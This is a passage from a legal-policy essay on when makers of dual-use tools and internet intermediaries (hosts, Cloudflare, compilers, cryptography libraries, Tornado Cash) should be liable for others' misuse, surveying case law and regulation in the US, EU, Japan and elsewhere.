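| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, including thiodiglycol | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with countries outside the Convention |
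| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk and that industry makes in large commercial quantities | Declarations and inspections above higher amounts; countries outside the Convention must certify the intended use |

A chemical that appears on no schedule is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it, because the ban depends on the chemical's intended purpose. The schedules determine how closely governments monitor trade in a chemical.

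Rules on explosives ingredients apply closer to the final buyer. Since 2021 an EU regulation has barred private individuals from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, although member states may license some purchases. Sellers must check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use. They and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, for instance when a customer orders an unusual quantity or can't explain what the chemical is for.

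American regulation has unevenly filled the gaps left by the courts. The 2005 rules on cold medicine required much of what the Arkansas counties had wanted. In 2007 Congress voted to have the government register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, but officials published draft rules in 2011 and still hadn't finished them a decade later. According to the families suing Amazon, Britain already controlled sales of sodium nitrite as a "reportable substance" while the company was selling it freely to Americans.

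Duties fixed in advance are fairer to companies. A manufacturer can find out what it must do before it sells anything, and a careful one doesn't lose business to a rival that skips the precaution. Legislators can also give duties to shops that manufacturers don't control, which answers Hansen's point about who could have acted. Fixed duties rely less on the judgment of jurors, who may overestimate how predictable a bombing was once it has happened.

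Fixed rules are less fair if companies can shape them and then rely on them. Fertiliser and medicine manufacturers allegedly fought restrictions, and the judges then counted it in their favour that they had broken no rule. Lobbying is lawful, and it would be wrong to punish a company for opposing a bad proposal. But compliance should protect a seller only where the rules dealt with the danger in question. Fixed rules also burden harmless customers and usually do nothing to compensate the injured.

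Some of these weaknesses disappear when courts use the rules in later lawsuits. As Russell explained, a judge can treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence if the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that type of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it protected. If a seller failed to report a suspicious order and the chemicals were used in a bomb, the victims could point to a definite duty that the seller had breached. They would still have to prove that a report would have stopped the attack.

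Judging companies after harm occurs remains necessary for dangers that no rule covers yet. Amazon's critics allege that it received letters from bereaved parents years before the lawsuits. A company that receives such letters can withdraw the product the same day, while a legislature may take years to respond.

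## Control over use, and the companies that run the web

Once Amazon had posted a package of sodium nitrite, it could not control how the buyer used it. The hosting company in the hospital case still owned the server during the attack and could have switched it off at any moment. Many people feel that someone with that power ought to use it. Courts in at least six countries have recently had to decide how far the law should require this of companies that carry, store or speed up web traffic.

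### Four kinds of control

A maker may control a tool's design, who gets it, how people use it, and whether they can keep it afterwards. Fertiliser manufacturers control design when they decide whether to add something that makes the product harder to detonate. A morphine wholesaler controls access when it fills or refuses a doctor's order. A telephone company controls use when it cuts off a line during a fraud, and a car manufacturer can recall a model with faulty brakes.

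The volunteers who write the compiler control only its design, whereas the hosting company can turn away customers, suspend them and delete their files. The host can do little to prevent misuse through design, because a computer that could run only harmless programs would be useless as a server.

Companies partly choose how much control to keep. The same firm can sell a program outright or run it on its own machines and charge for access. A company that chose to give up control therefore has a weaker excuse when it says it couldn't have stopped misuse. It can have good reasons for that choice, though, because software that reports nothing to its maker protects its users' privacy.

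### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Losses should therefore usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented them at the least expense.

Suppose criminals using rented servers do $10 million of damage to hospitals each year. Hosting companies could halve it by reading every complaint within an hour, at a cost of $500,000. Hospitals could halve it with better backups, but that would cost them $3 million. If hosts have to pay for the damage, they will start reading complaints, and society will be $4.5 million better off. The attackers could prevent all of the damage at no cost, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them because nobody can find them.

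The argument doesn't depend on who is to blame, so if good backups cost only $100,000, the hospitals would bear the loss even though they are the victims. It also has no obvious stopping point, because someone who contributed nothing to a harm may still be able to prevent it cheaply.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked a narrower question: when should the law penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly benefit from it, but might be able to prevent it? His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop the wrong by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman thought liability made sense under four conditions:

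1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Attacks on hospitals by untraceable criminals clearly meet the condition about deterrence. Hosts have some incentive to act without legal pressure, because other networks may block a company known for harbouring criminals, but in the hospital case the host still didn't read the complaint. Whether detection is affordable depends on what the law requires. Reading complaints is cheap, but inspecting every customer's files would be expensive and intrusive, and would reveal little if the files were encrypted.

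Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, because an attacker who loses one server can rent another the same afternoon. A legal duty will therefore do only limited good unless it covers most of the market.

Gatekeeper duties are already common outside the internet. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that environmental, employment, consumer-protection and discrimination law all require large companies to police other firms they deal with.

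### Over-blocking, private policing and the penalty for looking

A gatekeeper that is liable for the harm it lets through, but not for the harmless activity it blocks, will block too much. Suppose a host makes $10 from a customer and receives a complaint that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a $50,000 judgment. The expected loss is $50, so the host will drop the customer, even if almost all customers in that position are innocent. Calabresi's sum ought to include what the innocent customers and their readers lose.

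French blocking orders provide some evidence of carelessness. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered several operators of DNS resolvers, which look up the numerical address behind a website's name, to block six domains showing pirated tennis. Van der Sar found in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* that the list had grown to 118 domains by late October and that nobody had removed any. One was a site the US government had seized months earlier, and two belonged to TorrentFreak, the copyright news site he writes for. Blocking a dead site does little damage, but these entries suggest that nobody was checking the list. In Italy, where the "Piracy Shield" system aims to block reported addresses within 30 minutes, a mistaken entry cut off part of Google Drive for several hours in October 2024.

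Another objection is that gatekeepers act as private police. A court has to hear both sides and give reasons, but a company can usually close an account without doing either. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes making firms enforce the law as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed system will create "unaccountable authority".

Rules based on control can also punish companies for trying to keep order. In 1991 an American judge treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop and held that it was not liable for defamatory statements it didn't know about. In 1995 another judge held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable as a publisher because it screened its users' messages for offensive language. A company reading both rulings would have concluded that it was safer not to screen anything. A court could avoid this by judging companies on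 the control they could have used instead of the control they did use, but then every company would have a reason to watch all its users.

### Three legislative bargains

Congress rejected the Prodigy ruling in 1996 by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that the protection continues even after a victim has complained.

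Section 230 removes the pressure to over-block and the penalty for checking content, but it protects a service that ignores complaints as much as one that reads them. It is also broad enough that in 2003 another appeal court applied it to a malicious program one user had sent to another through AOL. The host in the hospital case would probably rely on that ruling in an American court, although renting out a server is not obviously publishing.

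The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 requires more of companies in return for its "safe harbour", which protects them from copyright damages. To qualify, a host must remove infringing material after receiving a proper notice. Hosts and access providers, the companies that connect homes and businesses to the internet, must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Neither has to monitor its users.

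The European Union sets different rules for different types of service, first in a directive of 2000 and then in the Digital Services Act of 2022. A "mere conduit", such as an access provider, is not liable for what passes through if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter it. A cache, which keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, has similar protection with a few more conditions. A host loses protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", and regulators can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor, and a company doesn't lose protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal content.

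This arrangement follows differences in control more closely than Section 230 does. Under it, a company can owe victims no compensation but still have a duty to help stop the harm. The Act protects intermediaries from liability for content they unknowingly carry, but national authorities may still order them to block it under other laws (EU DisinfoLab, 2026).

### From video recorders to internet connections

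American copyright law has the longest series of rulings on toolmakers and misuse. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. People mostly used the machine to record television programmes and watch them later, which the majority considered lawful. Because the Betamax was capable of substantial lawful use, selling it did not make Sony liable for buyers' copyright infringement.

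Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale, so it couldn't control what they recorded. It did control the design, but making a machine that couldn't record broadcasts would have prevented lawful recording as well as unlawful recording.

The file-sharing service Napster had much more control, because its computers indexed the songs users offered. An appeal court held in 2001 that Napster was probably liable, partly because it could have blocked infringing songs. Grokster and StreamCast then distributed software that worked without a central index, so they couldn't see or stop what users copied. Lower courts ruled in their favour, which rewarded them for giving up control.

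The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The companies had advertised to former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The justices held that a company is liable if it takes active steps to encourage infringement, however many lawful uses its product has. They added that failing to filter would not by itself make a company liable. Giving up control was therefore lawful on its own, but in this case it helped to prove that the companies intended people to infringe.

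*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider that had kept control over the use of its service. Cox connects about 6 million subscribers and can disconnect any of them. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections people had used to infringe copyright. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, then suspended the connection until the subscriber responded, and considered termination after the thirteenth. In that period it terminated service for 32 subscribers for infringement and for hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about.

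A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded the music companies $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit threw out that award in 2024. Vicarious liability applies to those who can supervise an infringer and profit directly from the infringement, and the court held that Cox did not profit directly because it earned the same fees whether or not its subscribers infringed. But the court upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that it is enough to supply a service to someone you know will infringe. The Supreme Court reviewed only that point.

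Writing for seven justices, Justice Thomas held that a provider must intend people to use its service for infringement. This can be proved only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Cox had done neither. The music companies objected that nobody would need the DMCA's safe harbour if access providers weren't liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences and doesn't make anybody liable. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

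Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other grounds for liability without good reason. She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. But she concluded that Cox was at most indifferent, because it knew only which connection an infringer had used, not whether the infringer was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its connections also served universities, hospitals or smaller internet providers with thousands of customers.

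She also warned that, under the majority's rule, a customer could tell a seller that a more scrupulous provider had cut him off after years of piracy, and still buy a new connection without putting the seller at any risk. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect.

Sotomayor's example is a good objection to the majority's rule, but her reason for excusing Cox is less convincing. If a family's connection has produced a dozen notices, Cox can know it is helping an infringer without knowing which family member is responsible. Not knowing who is responsible matters more because disconnecting the family punishes the others too, and disconnecting a hospital over a downloaded album would be absurd. Cox could cut off connections, and did when customers didn't pay their bills, but it had little ability to cut off only the infringer. The 32 terminations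 are also weak evidence of bad faith if warnings did stop most infringers.

The law firm McGuireWoods suggests in *SCOTUS Copyright Decision a Big Win for ISPs* (2026) that the *Cox* ruling may also benefit cloud storage, hosting and payment companies, but not every host will benefit. Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company, had advertised "DMCA Ignored" servers and allegedly disregarded more than 500 notices about pirated television. In 2025 it failed to appear in court and lost a $42 million judgment to the broadcaster DISH, which it later tried to escape by citing *Cox*. Van der Sar, in *Judge Won’t Let ‘DMCA-Ignored’ Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, reports that a Seattle judge rejected the attempt in November 2026, partly because *Cox* left vicarious liability unchanged. Advertising servers as "DMCA Ignored" would also be good evidence of inducement.

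Bills in both chambers of Congress would let courts order access providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*.

### Whether lower layers should act more rarely

Engineers describe the internet as a stack of layers. In debates about harmful content, the lower layers are the companies furthest from the content, and they usually have the least precise control.

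| Company | What it does | The least it can usually cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as YouTube | Publishes what its users post | One post |
| Host | Stores a customer's site or runs its server | A file or an account |
| Content-delivery network | Keeps copies of a site near its readers and absorbs attacks on it | A site's use of the network; the original stays on the host |
| DNS resolver | Looks up the address behind a site's name | A whole domain, for people who use that resolver |
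| Access provider | Connects a home or business to the internet | A whole site for its subscribers, or one subscriber's connection |

The American company Cloudflare runs a content-delivery network that serves about a fifth of all websites. In 2017 it dropped the neo-Nazi site *The Daily Stormer*. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet, and added that nobody should have that power. In 2019 Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan after a gunman who had posted there carried out a mass shooting in El Paso. On 31 August 2022 it compared itself to a telephone company, which doesn't cut people off for saying awful things. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people, citing an immediate threat to human life.

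Cloudflare had rarely withdrawn protection from a site, but nobody could have predicted from its stated policies when it would. It said that after it dropped the first two sites, authoritarian governments asked it to withdraw protection from human-rights groups and quoted its own justifications. Withdrawing protection leaves a site's content on the web but exposes the site to attackers who try to knock it offline with floods of junk traffic, so whether it stays online may depend on vigilantes.

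In the United States, two wedding dress makers sued Cloudflare because shops selling imitations had copied their photographs. Futurum Group's *Ruling in Cloudflare copyright infringement case clarifies liability framework* quotes their argument that Cloudflare let visitors load the infringing sites much faster. Nemeroff's *In a win for the Internet, federal court rejects copyright infringement claim*, on Cloudflare's blog, describes the judge's 2021 decision to reject the claim. The judge reasoned that deleting Cloudflare's copies would have left the photographs on the hosts' servers, where visitors could still see them.

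German judges were less sympathetic. Universal Music complained in 2019 that the site DDL-Music was linking to illegal copies of an album by Sarah Connor. IPKat's *Cloudflare liable for copyright infringement by providing CDN services* (2024) explains that the appeal court in Cologne held Cloudflare liable for its delivery network but not for its resolver. The distinction is reasonable, because the operator of a delivery network has a contract with the site and can end it, while the operator of a resolver looks up addresses for readers and has no relationship with the sites.

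Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, hesitated to confirm the ruling. In its July 2025 order *Content Delivery Network*, it asked the EU's Court of Justice what test to apply to delivery networks. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Liability Dispute Between Universal Music and Cloudflare Reaches EU’s Highest Court* explains that much depends on whether Cloudflare is a cache or a host. Universal says Cloudflare keeps some files for up to a year. The German judges seem open to the idea that storage can still count as temporary if its only purpose is to make a site faster or safer.

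In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered Cloudflare to pay four publishers about 500 million yen for aiding two manga piracy sites that drew more than 300 million visits a month. According to *Don't Aid pirates* (Ebata, 2026), the judges objected less to the technology than to Cloudflare's failure to check who its customers were. The publishers had obtained disclosure orders from an American court, but unverified account details do little to identify a pirate. The court also noted that Cloudflare had received notices and could have stopped serving the sites.

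The Japanese ruling is about control over who gets the tool. Identity checks would let victims pursue the actual wrongdoer without requiring Cloudflare to judge anybody's content. The checks would also deter some dissidents and whistleblowers with good reasons to stay anonymous.

French and Italian authorities have focused on blocking orders. In December 2024 a Milan court ordered Cloudflare to block pirated football across its content delivery network, DNS resolver and other services, according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Must Block ‘Piracy Shield’ Domains and IP Addresses Across its Service*. A year later Italy's communications regulator fined the company €14.25 million for not complying with its blocking rules. Cloudflare said that filtering its resolver was "impossible" without slowing it down, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate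 Sites*. An administrative court in Rome upheld the fine in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026). The European Commission criticised the Italian system in 2025 for its lack of oversight, according to Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet*.

French law lets sports broadcasters seek measures against any online entity "in a position to help". This is close to a pure form of the argument from control, and *France Keeps Breaking the Internet to Stop Piracy* objects that the principle has no natural limit. But in March 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found blocking by Google, Cloudflare and Cisco feasible and proportionate, according to Advanced Television's *Canal+ welcomes Paris Court anti-piracy DNS ruling* (2026).

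France's highest administrative court took a similar view in July, when it upheld an order that Cloudflare block 19 addresses linked to Russian media under EU sanctions. The judges reasoned that the burden could not be excessive because Cloudflare already offered customers free malware blocking. EU DisinfoLab replies that the comparison is weak because some people want to reach Russian media, unlike malware, and can easily switch to another resolver to do so.

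A lower Paris court was more pragmatic in October 2026. The broadcaster Canal+ had asked it to penalize Cloudflare €50,000 per site per day because the company blocked pirate sites through its delivery network but not through its resolver. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026) reports that the judges refused, relying partly on Canal+'s own statistics. Canal+ could still appeal.

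Smaller companies have fewer options. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, runs a resolver that millions of people use because it refuses to look up domains known to spread malware. Van der Sar reports in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Rejects French Piracy Blocks, Weighs Exit* that Quad9 refused to block the pirated tennis, arguing that it couldn't reliably limit the block to French users. The court imposed a penalty of €1,000 a day, and in November 2026 Quad9 stopped serving France, so its users there, possibly including hospitals, lost its protection against malware. By then the tennis season was over and the order had expired, according to Van der Sar in *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs*.

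Companies at lower layers should therefore act more rarely, but this works better as a rule about who should act first than as an exemption. A victim should normally start with the company that can remove the harmful material without affecting anything else, which is usually the platform or the host. The preamble to the Digital Services Act recommends something similar. If the host conceals itself, or advertises that it ignores complaints, a delivery network may be the only company that can act and that a court can reach.

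Even then, a delivery network can often take a more precise step than dropping a customer, such as telling the victim who the host is. During the German dispute, Cloudflare refused to reveal the address behind DDL-Music and referred Universal to its programme for approved complainants. Universal belonged to an organisation in that programme, so it may have had a quicker route than suing. A duty to identify the host to victims without such a membership would be a small burden on Cloudflare and would not require it to decide what belongs on the web.

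## Compilers and cryptography libraries

Cloudflare can stop serving a pirate site at any time because the site's traffic runs through Cloudflare's machines. The volunteers who publish the compiler in the hospital case cannot stop anyone from using a downloaded copy, and because the source code is public, anyone can alter the program and pass it on. The same is true of the cryptography library. Yet governments seem never to have pursued the makers of compilers over misuse, while they have pursued makers of cryptographic software since the early 1990s.

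### Why nobody sues over compilers

No reported lawsuit or prosecution appears to have blamed a compiler's makers for a harmful program that somebody else built with it, even though criminals have been compiling viruses since the 1980s. This can't be only because compiler makers have too little money to be worth suing, since Apple and Microsoft publish compilers. But the absence of cases is weak evidence of what the law is, because no judge has had to reject such a claim.

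Part of the explanation applies to all software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes a "liability wall" around American software developers. Tort law mostly deals with physical harm, lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for a programmer, and users must accept licences that disclaim all liability. These obstacles explain the shortage of suits over faulty programs better than the shortage of suits over misuse, because the hospital's patient never accepted the compiler's licence and so isn't bound by its disclaimer. The article also notes that no American statute protects software in general from tort claims, so a court would need some other reason to dismiss the patient's suit.

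One possible reason not to hold a compiler's makers liable for misuse is that a compiler contributes the same thing to all software. The hospital's own records system was compiled, just as the attacker's program was. If supplying something all software needs were enough for liability, the makers of the processor and the operating system would also be liable for every computer crime. This is a good reason not to hold anyone liable merely for supplying such a tool, but it would not protect volunteers who added an option for hiding programs from antivirus software, because ordinary software doesn't need one.

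The availability of free substitutes is a weaker excuse. GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, are both free, so withdrawing one would do little to prevent misuse, but each team could excuse itself by pointing to the other's compiler. As with the hosting company, the existence of alternatives doesn't excuse a supplier who knowingly helps a criminal.

A compiler also can't reliably tell good programs from bad ones, partly for mathematical reasons. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that scramble a user's files. For any program P, they could write a new one that runs P in a sealed-off part of memory and scrambles the files if P stops. Since the new program would scramble the files only if P stops, the detector could be used to determine whether any program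 stops, which is impossible. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

The theorem rules out only a perfect detector, and antivirus companies make useful imperfect ones. A more serious difficulty is that whether a program is harmful is often impossible to tell from its code. A program that encrypts a whole disk protects an owner who runs it, but an intruder can use the same program for extortion. Even a good detector would not stop an attacker who deleted it from the compiler's source code.

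The volunteers also have no contact with their users, but some other compiler suppliers do. Several companies compile code on their own machines for customers with accounts. If one of them received a complaint that a customer was building ransomware, it could suspend the account, so its position would be close to the hosting company's. The volunteers' best defence therefore comes from how they distribute the compiler, which leaves them no way to cut anyone off.

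Software makers are easier to sue when they could have removed a dangerous feature. In 2021 a US appeals court let parents sue Snap over a "speed filter" that displayed how fast a user was moving, after a crash killed three young men. Hyperdimensional counts the case among those that have weakened software makers' protection from lawsuits. Snap could have removed the filter and kept the rest of its app, but a compiler that couldn't build file-encrypting programs couldn't build backup software either.

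### Licences that limit purpose

Copyright still gives the volunteers some legal control over the compiler after they publish it. They could license it on condition that nobody uses it for extortion, but it would then no longer count as free or open-source software. The Free Software Foundation's definition begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences that exclude any person, group or "field of endeavor".

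These rules exist partly for practical reasons. An operating system may combine thousands of programs by different authors, and if each author banned a different use, a user would have to obey every ban at once. Bans can also outlast their purpose. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Initiative's definition, gave the example of a Berkeley circuit-design program whose licence barred the South African police from using it. Altered versions still had to carry the ban after apartheid ended.

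Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation and wrote the first version of GCC, argued that a licence forbidding torture would not prevent it, because authors enforce licences through the state, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the licence.

Some programmers imposed limits anyway. In 2002 Douglas Crockford released software for the JSON data format under a licence requiring that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Companies' lawyers couldn't tell what this prohibited, and Crockford said that IBM had asked for permission to do evil and he had granted it. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, barred them from including code under the licence. The maintainers of the Java version dropped the condition in 2022 and put the code in the public domain.

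In 2018 the maintainers of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, banned companies that worked with American immigration enforcement from using it, then reversed the ban within days. Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License of 2019 forbids uses that violate human rights. The Open Source Initiative said it was not an open-source licence, and few large projects have adopted it.

Purpose limits in a licence can have legal force, since an American appeal court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. Such a limit might therefore influence a large company that employs lawyers, but is unlikely to influence an extortionist who is already risking prison. Leaving out a clause that the attacker would have ignored does not make the compiler's volunteers more to blame. Publishers of some open-weight models have nonetheless revived purpose limits.

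### Software sold to criminals

Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. According to International Business Times UK's *What is NanoCore?* (2018), he sold it on a hacking forum between 2012 and 2016 for $25. Buyers could use it to steal passwords and secretly switch on victims' webcams. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017) reports that criminals used it to infect, or try to infect, tens of thousands of computers.

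Graham Cluley's *NanoCore’s author didn’t hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway* points out that nobody accused Huddleston of using the program to attack anyone himself. Before his plea, he told a reporter that he wrote it for schools and small businesses that needed cheap remote support, and that he disabled the copies of buyers he caught hacking. Many respectable companies sell remote-support software. But in July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he intended the program to be used maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018).

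He admitted intent, which clearly distinguishes him from the compiler's volunteers, but this meant that no court had to decide whether he would have been guilty if he had only known that many buyers were criminals. He also ran Net Seal, a system for checking software licences, and for a fee he used it to help Zachary Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Running Net Seal kept him in contact with customers after the sale, but he had no such contact with people who used the pirated copies of NanoCore that circulated online.

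Prosecutors charged Huddleston with aiding intrusions that had taken place. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, selling a program can itself be an offence if the program was designed or adapted primarily for computer crime and the seller intends it to be used that way. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the design condition alone should exclude most dual-use tools. A compiler clearly doesn't meet that condition. NanoCore is harder to classify because it shared functions with ordinary support software but also let users secretly watch people through their webcams, which technicians rarely need to do.

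The word "adapted" extends the treaty to lawful programs that someone modifies for crime. For example, someone who takes a lawful support program and removes the notice telling users that a stranger is connected may have adapted it for crime. The treaty also covers some people who write no code, since the Council of Europe says that "making available" such a program includes compiling links that help people find it.

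Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is "likely to be used" for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't intend that use. Read literally, this could cover the author of a password-testing program who expects criminals to download it. Official guidance therefore directs prosecutors to consider whether the program is widely available and has a substantial number of legitimate users. That is sensible, but an exemption in the statute would protect such an author better than prosecutors' restraint does.

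### Cryptography as a munition

The cryptography library's maintainers could have foreseen their part in the hospital attack since 1996, when the researchers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how it would work. The attacker's program creates a random key on the hospital's computer and encrypts the files with it. It then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key and deletes the original. Only the attacker's private key, which the attacker keeps, can recover it. Banks use the same two kinds of encryption to protect customers' connections, so the maintainers can't remove either one.

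Governments worried about cryptography long before ransomware became common. During the Cold War and for some years afterwards, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s, officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys Netscape offered to Americans allowed 2^88 times as many.

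Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit export keys in August 1995 by running about 120 computers for eight days. Export controls had left foreign customers with this weak encryption. Some websites and browsers still supported the export settings long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make them use those settings. This is a good reason to be wary of weakening a general-purpose tool to control misuse, since much of the damage falls on people who use it lawfully.

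The best-known investigation of a cryptographer also concerned exports. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether he had broken export law. MIT Press printed the source code as a book in 1995, because officials did not usually treat books as munitions. In January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the investigation without charging him or explaining why.

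Federal investigators never accused Phil Zimmermann of helping a criminal who had used PGP, his encryption program. He knew that criminals would use it, but human-rights groups used it too, and he could not take it back from either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the *Washington Post* reported that he felt overwhelmed by guilt. He replied that he had wept for the victims but did not regret publishing PGP. Grief without guilt seems the right response if publishing it was justified, and it was justified if many people needed the protection and he could not give it only to them.

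### Whether publishing code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a message, into a way to encrypt messages. The US government let people export hash functions freely but told Bernstein he needed an arms licence for Snuffle, so he sued in 1995.

A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules for exporting encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little access to the courts. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before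 any rehearing, and a judge dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003. The 1999 opinion therefore has no binding force, although people often cite it as settled law.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one to export the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export rules, which had changed by then. It also said that courts should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

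That qualification mattered the following year, when another appeal court upheld an order against the magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that the order was aimed at what the program did. An author who explains an encryption method is therefore in a strong position, but a program's status as speech does not protect everything someone does with it. The speech argument is even less help to a company that runs the program for customers.

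Export rules no longer burden most open-source cryptographers. Since 2021, people in the United States have been able to publish source code for standard encryption methods without notifying the government, though they must still do so for non-standard methods.

### Tornado Cash

The Council of Europe's report treats encryption and anonymous communication as legitimate in principle, but lets countries punish some abuses of anonymity. Legitimate use and abuse can be hard to separate, as with Tornado Cash, a "mixer" for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Anyone can see payments between numbered accounts on Ethereum.

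A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, together with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later the user withdraws the money to a new account by proving mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Criminals can use this to hide stolen money, but it also lets honest people keep their finances private from strangers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, said he had used it to donate to Ukraine.

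Tornado Cash had several parts, and its developers did not control them equally:

| Part | What it did | Who could change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid withdrawals automatically | Nobody after May 2020, when the developers gave up their access |
| Website | Gave users an easy way to reach the pools | The developers |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for a fee, so that a new account needed no money in it | Separate operators, under a system the developers had helped design |
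| TORN token | Let holders vote on changes and was worth money | The holders, including the founders |

In August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, banned Americans from using Tornado Cash. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports OFAC's allegation that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $600 million that North Korean hackers had stolen from the makers of the game Axie Infinity. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, replied that $7 billion was roughly everything that had ever passed through the service, and estimated that about $1.5 billion of it was criminal. Even by that estimate, about a fifth of the money was criminal, a far larger share of misuse than a compiler's volunteers would expect for their own software.

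Six users challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its powers. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026), OFAC can block "property", and the judges held that programs nobody can alter do not count. They reasoned that nobody owns the pools because nobody can exclude others from using them. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The pools kept running while the sanctions were in force, so the sanctions mainly deterred people who were willing to obey them.

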